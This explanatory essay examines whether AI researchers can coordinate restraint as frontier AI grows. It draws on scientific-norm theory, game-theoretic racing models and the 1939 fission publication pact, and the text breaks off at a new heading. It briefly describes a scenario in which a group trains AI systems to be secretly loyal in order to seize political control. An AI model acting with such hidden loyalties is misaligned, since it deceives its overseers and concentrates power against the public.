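# Can a unified scientific community coordinate the development of advanced AI as its capabilities grow?

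## What it means for scientists to coordinate a technology

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, comes from a small number of firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The firms compete for customers and investors, and governments see national power at stake. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Yet the firms' researchers belong to one scientific field and share much of their training. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Some in the field hope that they can govern the technology as colleagues.

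That hope had prominent backers in autumn 2026. By mid-September the heads of rival AI companies were calling for restraint. But Connor Martin, the national-security specialist interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal figures on the progress of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He hoped the figures would be a step towards a shared scientific basis for "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development.

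A scientific community is made up of the researchers in a field. Journals, conferences, training and reputation connect them, even when they work for different employers and live under different governments. They coordinate when they follow a common rule that any of them could break.

### Publication, development and safety standards

Scientists can agree on rules about what they publish, what they build and how fast, or which safety standards they apply before training or using a system. Agreeing on one of these does not mean they agree on the others. They could withhold a result from journals but continue the experiment, or stop the experiment but publish everything they had learned so far. Laboratories that run identical safety tests may still race each other.

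Pachocki's proposal involves all three. Releasing his figures on the perplexity of OpenAI's models was a decision about publication. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. He also asked developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he asked for shared norms on testing models before their first use as well. OpenAI could publish the figures on its own, but the limits and the testing norms require other firms to take part.

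### Why holding back needs more agreement than sharing

Scientists can benefit from sharing results even if some groups don't take part. If half the groups in a field publish, everyone can build on that half, and a group that doesn't publish withholds only its own work. An agreement to hold back has to include nearly everyone able to act, because a single group can undo the others' restraint by publishing the dangerous result or training the system the others agreed not to train.

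The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He argued that if enough teams are close to the state of the art, at least one can be expected to go ahead with superintelligent AI even without adequate safeguards. Formal models of unilateral action and of racing specify when this happens. Safety standards are an intermediate case. A test that four out of five firms apply protects those firms' customers, but it does little about a danger that the fifth firm's system poses to everyone.

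Who counts as able to act depends partly on timing. A laboratory two years behind need not join a six-month pause. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, quotes an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, the projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Qian objects that nobody seems able to say how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington wanted a larger one before slowing down, but none of them had a clear answer when Qian asked how large.

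ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a more hopeful estimate. It puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models or copying techniques that American firms have already proven. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States could slow down alone and keep more of its lead than many people expect. The argument depends on an estimate of how much Chinese laboratories borrow, which is hard to measure from outside. If it is right, a slowdown would need the consent of only some of the laboratories training large models. This would not hold for limits on publication, since any laboratory can read a paper the day it appears.

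### How science coordinates without a central authority

Scientists have shared their work for centuries. In *The Republic of Science*, Michael Polanyi (1962) compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle to explain how scientists coordinate with nobody in charge. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces to a separate room get little done, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. They do better working in sight of one another, because each piece one of them places shows the others which step has become possible. Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment. He thought markets were a special case of it, in which buyers and sellers adjust to prices as scientists adjust to published results. He argued that scientists working in complete isolation would soon exhaust the problems they already had, and progress would stop.

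The jigsaw works only if the helpers show their pieces, and a scientist might have reasons not to. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, had already described the norms that get results into the open. Scientists had never codified them. Merton inferred them from custom, from writings on the scientific spirit and from scientists' indignation when a colleague broke the rules. He counted four:

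- Communism, in the sense of common ownership: findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition.
- Universalism: scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race, religion or class of the person making it, and scientific careers are open to talent.
- Disinterestedness: the profession's controls keep scientists from serving private interests with spurious claims, whatever their personal motives.
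- Organised scepticism: scientists suspend judgement and examine beliefs by evidence and logic, including beliefs that other institutions hold sacred.

Scientists have an incentive to follow the first norm, because recognition is the only property they have in a discovery and it comes with publication. This leads to disputes over priority and to disapproval of scientists who keep results to themselves. Merton's example was Henry Cavendish, whom people admired as a scientist but faulted for not communicating important discoveries. A little of this exchange of findings for recognition survives in commercial AI. After OpenAI released its perplexity figures, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and added that it had shared more than Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

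Merton thought scientists' disinterestedness depended on other experts being able to check their work. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists are more honest than other people, and attributed the rarity of fraud to this policing. The control weakens when experts cannot check the work. The perplexity figures did receive organised scepticism, though it was limited to the evidence that one company chose to release. Within two days, Cotra and Denain (2026) had examined the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, and discussed what further data would help to interpret the change.

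Of Merton's norms, universalism has held up worst under pressure. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck and Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto supporting their country, and scientists on both sides were soon accusing the enemy's researchers of dishonesty and incompetence. Merton thought, perhaps rightly, that this confirmed the norm, because the accusers condemned nationalistic bias as a fault. But a norm for judging scientific claims does not settle whether a physicist should work for his own army, and Merton himself observed that war can turn scientists into men of war.

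Sociologists have argued about the four norms ever since, and some critics have proposed opposing "counternorms". The larger difficulty for controlling a technology is that the norms encourage scientists to release their results. Merton wrote that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when there is no ulterior motive, so a community that wants to withhold a dangerous result has to act against one of its own norms. The norms also don't cover how fast to build a technology.

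Scientists have ways to enforce the rules they agree on, which Polanyi called scientific opinion. No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge work close to their own, and these overlapping areas of expertise carry common standards across science. Referees apply those standards when they reject papers, universities when they hire, and funders when they award grants. Scientists also face an audience of their peers at conferences. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and present their work, because it builds their reputation, so a firm that wants the best researchers has a selfish reason to be open. The field's opinion therefore also influences companies through their staff.

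These levers work on people who want a post, a grant or the esteem of their peers, but much less on an organisation with its own money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and no grants committee could withhold that money. Polanyi was describing academic science, and he openly set aside the vast amount of work done in industrial and government laboratories, where frontier AI is built.

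He also doubted that anyone could steer research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it", he wrote; the Soviet Union had stopped genetics for twenty-five years. In January 1945, months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for relativity. The argument fits AI only in part. A company can steer the training of a large model because it schedules the training, buys the hardware for it and can postpone it. The company will find it harder to foresee what the finished model will be able to do. Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

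### Kinds of openness

Openness means making results, methods, code, data, models or plans available to people outside the group that produced them. Bostrom treated it as several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree, and AI has examples of each.

OpenAI's perplexity figures for thirteen models are an example of an open finding. As an example of open code, Bostrom noted in 2017 that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released software platforms that help others build machine-learning systems. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that academic researchers released in 2009, is a well-known example of open data. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Baidu published the weights of a lower-cost model in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's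 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Safety methods can also be open. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and its rival DeepMind jointly published a way to train systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Anthropic was open about its plans when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks.

A laboratory can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. In the same month that it released its perplexity figures, OpenAI allowed only approved security customers to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, but no perplexity record from them or any other laboratory is available to compare with OpenAI's. Frontier laboratories usually treat such figures as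 trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques to be clearly good, as long as it did not lead to too much openness of other kinds. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, since rivals who expect to share in each other's success have less reason to cut corners. He was wary of openness about science and source code, because if every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more teams end up near the front. In Polanyi's mechanism, scientists coordinate their work through published results, but those results also increase the number of groups that would have to agree to a later halt.

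### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

Four American companies stand out, but their order depends on the measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 65 points in late November. OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked above the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. In blind voting by users of the Arena website, Google's models took the first three places and the highest Chinese entry came twenty-second, according to the weekly table in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

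The Chinese technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance trail them, as do younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Mehran Gul (2026) counts three leading American firms against a changing group of dozens in China. But since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six months behind, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine.

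An agreement among the leading American laboratories would therefore need only a few signatures. How long it could hold without the Chinese laboratories depends on how far they trail the American ones, and on how much of that gap comes from their following American work.

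## Why coordination should get harder as a project grows, and why it might not

In a young field, the scientific community contains nearly everyone able to do the work, and a researcher who breaks an agreement gains little more than a paper. The common argument that this cannot last starts with the growing rewards. As a technology becomes more capable, whoever has the best version stands to earn more money or win more wars, which gives people more reason to break an agreement. The rewards also attract firms and governments that never belonged to the community and feel no obligation to it.

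Costs also rise. Once universities and grant-makers can no longer cover them, scientists need funding from a company or a state, which can then decide what they publish and when they must finish. They may agree with colleagues at a rival laboratory that everyone should slow down, but they also have obligations under contracts or security clearances, and an employer can replace those who resign. Firms also keep secrets from competitors, and states from enemies, so researchers can no longer tell from the journals whether others are holding back. The physicists who tried to withhold their results on nuclear fission faced most of these problems within a few years.

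Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, thought AI might go the same way. They wrote that scientists who strongly preferred to share their knowledge were leading its development, but that states might want faster and more secret development as the rewards became apparent. American politicians now talk about the rewards openly, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues see the danger as a security dilemma,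 in which each state races because it fears what the other would do with a decisive lead. They don't think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

As a project grows, some changes make coordination harder and others make it easier. A larger prize attracts competitors, but higher costs keep some of them out. Secrecy hides broken promises, but it also keeps useful results from people who might otherwise join the race. Several formal models help separate these effects.

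### The unilateralist's curse

An agreement to hold back can fail even if nobody is greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of people who can each take some step that affects everyone. Each wants only the common good and acts only if they judge the step to be worth taking. But their judgements contain errors, and any one of them can act alone, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who thinks it is a good idea.

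One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it for what they saw as the public good, because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

If each of *N* actors independently defects with probability *p*, none defects with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so at least one defects with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 5%, this probability is about 23% for five actors, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty, even though each actor is just as trustworthy in the larger groups.

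Bostrom and colleagues derived *p* from the step's true value, which is negative if the step is harmful. Suppose the true value is −1 and people's estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit, and the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%. If the true value were −3, each person's chance of making the mistake would be about 1 in 700, and the chance that anyone in a group of twenty acts would be less than 3%. The curse is therefore worst for steps whose harm is moderate or disputed, and AI researchers dispute whether training the next model would be harmful.

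These figures are correct only if people make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a field whose members share their training and read the same papers. If everyone always reached the same verdict, the chance of a breach would stay at 5% however many actors there were. As an intermediate case, suppose that one time in ten a flawed safety study circulates and gives each actor a 50% chance of breaking the agreement, and that otherwise they all keep it. Each actor still breaks the agreement 5% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one of twenty does so falls from 64% to about 10%. When the agreement does fail, though, about ten of them break it at once. A close scientific community would then have fewer lone defectors but be more exposed to shared errors.

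The curse also works in reverse. A single pessimist can block a treaty that everybody must ratify, just as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Likewise, if a proposed pause in AI development takes effect only once every laboratory has signed, any one laboratory can block it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested three remedies. First, people can pool their evidence and reasoning before they act, unless the evidence is itself dangerous. Second, they can discount their own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than an item seems to be worth. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates the value to be above zero, but two actors should each wait for an estimate of 0.54, and four should each wait for an estimate of 1. Third, people can defer to a group decision, made through a vote, a law or an agreed procedure, even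 if they still disagree with it. American microbiologists did this in 1974 when they stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA until they could discuss the risks. Deferring to national law can fail for a technology that crosses borders, because the nation that judges a step most favourably is likely to allow it.

The strongest objection comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that many advances began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, a concession taken up in a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. They also considered Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars of past ages may have been so deferential that the curse did them good.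 Science now honours originality and being first, so that deference may have gone. This is a fair reply for today's science, but it gives no way to identify which of today's mavericks is right.

### Racing to the precipice

The actors in the unilateralist's curse want the same thing, but companies and states building advanced AI also want to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this competition affects safety.

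In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

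Each team therefore trades a better chance of winning against a worse chance that its AI will work. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level. When nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own, every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases, and it rises when skill counts for more than corner-cutting (a high μ). Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

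| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the outcome worse in every row, and so does greater enmity between them. Surprisingly, so does knowing where the teams stand. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team without that knowledge has no particular rival to fear.

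Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, so if skill matters enough, extra teams make a weak team less likely to win. When μ, the importance of skill, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

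The percentages are illustrations, since nobody can measure μ or *e* for real laboratories. The model also leaves out much of coordination, because teams choose their safety level once and cannot monitor rivals, respond to their actions or punish them for breaking promises. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could escape the equilibrium through agreements, and reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

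A laboratory experiment supports the basic mechanism. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their position in the race and their history with the other players affected their choices, but their general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not significantly predict them. Some kept choosing unsafe development even when they faced a substantial risk themselves. Decisions in a game are very different from those of a company's board, but the result suggests that putting more cautious people in charge would not be enough.

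### Whether rivals should know more about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger of knowing about rivals in a race depends on an assumption Armstrong's team had made, that the group with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a weaker group sometimes wins. If knowing about rivals always made a race more dangerous, much scientific openness would be harmful.

They kept most of the set-up, with two states in place of *n* teams, but added a measure, *m*, of how decisive a lead is. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where the e in this formula is the mathematical constant. At *m* = 0 both states are equally likely to win, and as *m* grows, a win for the state with the higher score approaches certainty.

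Suppose two equally capable states each value the other's success at zero. Both start at full safety, with an expected payoff of 0.50, and then one cuts its safety to 0.8. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises only to 55%, and since its technology will work only 80% of the time, its payoff falls to 0.44. If *m* is 10, the race is more decisive, so its chance of winning rises to 88% and its payoff rises to 0.70.

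Publishing capabilities then has two effects: states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so making capabilities public is usually safer than keeping them private. They expected races to be more decisive when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one than when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. By that test, a race to train larger versions of familiar models looks fairly decisive, which weakens the case for publishing capabilities. But a lead of a few months has not yet put any AI company out of its rivals' reach.

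Other work also suggests that more information helps coordination. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

Rivals can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes a deal in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. Shared knowledge has an advantage over money because it keeps the weaker state close enough to start racing again if the leader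 stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the rewards for coming first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small, partly because a leader far ahead has little reason to make one.

Such a trade would be harder to arrange in AI because, as Bostrom observed, basic research in the field produces general techniques with a very wide range of uses. An American laboratory would struggle to find discoveries that were valuable enough to persuade a rival to hold back but didn't also help the rival build the system it had promised not to build.

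These models mostly concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. An agreement also requires them to know whether the others are complying, and checking compliance can reveal capabilities. If AI companies agreed to stop at a certain level of perplexity, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed, an inspector who reported each company's exact score would also show the leader how close the next company was. Reporting only whether each company had crossed the limit would reveal much less.

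### Bostrom's case for partial openness

Bostrom gave two reasons why sharing science and code, which brings competitors closer together, could be dangerous near the end of the race.

Bostrom's first reason was that developers may not be able to finish some safety work until the rest of the system exists, because the work depends on its details. If the work takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do it and still be first, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival pass in order to do it. His second reason was that safety may reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer far in front can use it without losing the lead, at least until somebody finds a better method.

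Openness also has advantages for safety. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on what their system can do but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety. Outsiders can correct them, and may care more about safety, a public good from which the developer earns nothing. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, which was one of OpenAI's original reasons for being open.

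Bostrom therefore favoured partial openness, covering safety methods, goals and plans. He suggested that companies hold each other's shares or start joint ventures, so that rivals would have a stake in each other's success. He was undecided about openness on capabilities, because it would help society prepare but would also let a government see when to take over a project.

He also considered sharing results now and withholding them later. Results published long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so a laboratory loses little by sharing them early. But a laboratory that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share, and rivals who doubt the promise will keep racing.

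The proposal depends on sharing safety work without sharing much else, which is often difficult. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a method for training AI on human judgements. This was safety research, and it later helped turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. Plans are easier to share on their own, because a company can announce how long it will pause without explaining how its model works.

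### Why growth might make agreement easier

Rising costs could leave fewer parties to persuade. If each actor's chance of breaking ranks, *p*, is 5%, going from fifty actors to five cuts the chance of a breach from 92% to 23%. But the remaining actors are those with the most to gain, so *p* may rise. If it rises to 20%, the chance that at least one of the five breaks ranks is 67%, slightly higher than for twenty actors at 5%.

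Costs may not reduce the number of projects as far as five, either. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note that its writers called very uncertain, argues that growing costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also works against a monopoly. A laboratory that copies the leaders' methods can stay close to them while spending less, as several Chinese firms seem to have done. Costs help coordination most when followers can't copy the expensive part.

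A second reason for hope is that powerful systems may frighten everyone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low and never race if it is high. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can end the danger by stopping: they stop earlier when the risk is higher. But if the systems they have already built stay dangerous after they stop, only a growing risk restrains them, and even a severe risk cannot stop the race once it is no longer growing. Firms that already live with a high risk have less future to protect, so they lose little by adding slightly to the danger.

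People also have to believe the danger is real. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it, and that apparent success in controlling AGI could make governments and companies complacent. Accidents would be more convincing than arguments, but if the danger becomes obvious only near the end of the race, the rewards of winning will be most obvious then too, and whoever is ahead may decide that losing is the greater risk.

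A third possibility is that governments step in. A scientific community can refuse a defector a post or a prize, but a state can fine a company, withhold a licence or prosecute its managers. Within one country this could solve most of the problem, because a firm that trusts the law to bind its competitors loses little by slowing down. Between countries, their involvement helps only if the governments want restraint. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model that GovAI hosts, gives some hope. In it, a state that has fallen behind leaves a risky technology unused while it trails, provided the rivalry is only moderately hostile or its own abilities are limited. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and others in which a wide gap between states lowers the risk if they have little enmity and raises it if they are bitter enemies. An American lead could therefore lower or raise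 the risk, depending on how hostile the two governments are.

### The case for and against a single Western project

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. The most ambitious version would combine the leading Western laboratories into one project under American government supervision. Forethought's note gives arguments for and against this.

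The merged laboratories would have no Western competitor to race. Their combined computing power might widen the lead over China, giving them more time to slow down at the critical point. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection against theft.

Each benefit might be offset. Teams inside the project might still race one another. Regulation could restrain separate companies. These companies also have some reason to compete on safety by scrutinising each other's systems and publishing safety research. A large project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might respond by combining its own laboratories or trying harder to steal the model. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it would find pausing politically harder.

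The larger objection is that a single project could concentrate too much power. It would have no rival with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell outsiders its best systems. It would also work closely with the government. Forethought worries that a small group inside such a project could seize lasting political control, for instance by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to the group. Merging projects to make coordination easier would therefore also remove the people who could object if the coordinators misused their position.

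Careful design could reduce this risk. The project might do only the initial training and safety tests, and let several companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought doubted that such rules would survive once the project had become very powerful, because it could drop rules more easily than a company can escape competition. Forethought's best guess was that centralisation would do more harm than good, but it expected to change its mind if separate companies proved impossible to secure or regulate. It also put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher could accept Forethought's description of a single project and still want one.

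### The conditions on which the dispute turns

People who disagree about whether researchers can hold back a technology are often making different assumptions about five conditions:

- **The number of capable actors.** This includes anyone who could do the forbidden thing before the agreement ends, whether or not they belong to the scientific community. A group that can copy the work counts, even if it could not have done it first.
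- **The gain from defecting.** A brief lead is worth much less if rivals can soon steal or reproduce the result. The gain also shrinks if the defector would suffer from the same disaster as everyone else.
- **An enforcer.** Scientific opinion has little hold on a firm with its own money, or on a state, so they need a stronger check.
- **Visible compliance.** The others must be able to detect a breach early enough to respond.
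- **State interest.** Governments may be indifferent to the technology, want to restrain it or want to win it.

The last condition can change the other four. A government that wants restraint can license a few laboratories, punish those that break the rules and send inspectors. A government that wants to win can pay new firms to enter, reward the fastest and classify their work, which prevents foreign scientists from checking it.

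## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946: from a publication pact to state secrecy

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. The split, or fission, releases energy. If it also releases neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, about eighty doublings are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. At the start of 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons a fission released, so nobody knew whether a bomb was possible. Whoever measured the number first would have to decide whether to publish it.

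### Szilard's circle of trusted laboratories

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, thought of the chain reaction in 1933. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he suggested a wider scheme to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Under it, nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results with one another and tell nobody else.

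Leading British physicists were cool towards him. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and scientific secrecy was alien to them. Two of Merton's norms, common ownership of findings and disinterestedness, therefore counted against Szilard, who was trying to prevent a disaster. He expected this, and told Lindemann that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

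Szilard was living in New York when news of fission arrived there in January 1939, and he took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes the same misunderstanding between AI developers, who think it conservative to expect slow progress, and safety researchers, who think it conservative to prepare for fast progress.

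On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris. He explained that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists might therefore need to stop publishing on the subject. But he asked for nothing definite, and said he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

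The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing, and estimated about two neutrons per fission. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their work, German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. The physicists still sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but after a long discussion he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

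Ord points out that Fermi avoided the unilateralist's curse by deferring to the group. But the group that voted was three people in New York, and it did not include Joliot, who could also act alone.

His paper now reached them, and Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He also thought silence would put pressure on the French, because the Columbia group could read their results without revealing its own. The two men took the question to George Pegram, a senior physicist who oversaw the group, and Pegram put off deciding.

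### The telegram to Paris

While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends tried to bring in everyone else. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee and close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Paris on 31 March. It proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, but that the journals delay printing them until it was clear that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

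This was the 1935 plan with one improvement. A journal could hold a manuscript unpublished and certify the date it arrived, so the author could keep a discovery quiet and still get credit for it.

Many physicists accepted the pact. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He agreed anyway and drafted instructions to his institute in Copenhagen. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The organisers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone interested in fission neutrons in touch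 with the organisers.

Only the French remained. Weart reconstructed their reasons from letters and later interviews:

- They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and that nuclear power for industry would come much sooner. They pictured a bomb made of tons of natural uranium, which would indeed not have worked.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in principle.
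- They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact without precedent, and whoever broke it would eclipse them. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.
- If others published first, the French might struggle to raise the money for developing nuclear power.
- They doubted that papers passing between four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.
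- They thought the news was out. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group had already found what the French had just published. The Carnegie physicists had in fact seen a harmless side effect, a few neutrons that appear seconds after fission.

The French cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained the mistake about the Carnegie work and asked again whether they would delay. Joliot replied on 7 April, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now". A few days later Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group released its papers too.

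Weart found that only Columbia was then doing an experiment similar to the French one, but the French, like Fermi, supposed that physicists everywhere were racing to study fission neutrons. A pact on the neutron count needed only two groups at the time, and one of them was willing to wait. It failed because the French did not know how few rivals they had, and nobody they trusted had told them.

### What publication set off

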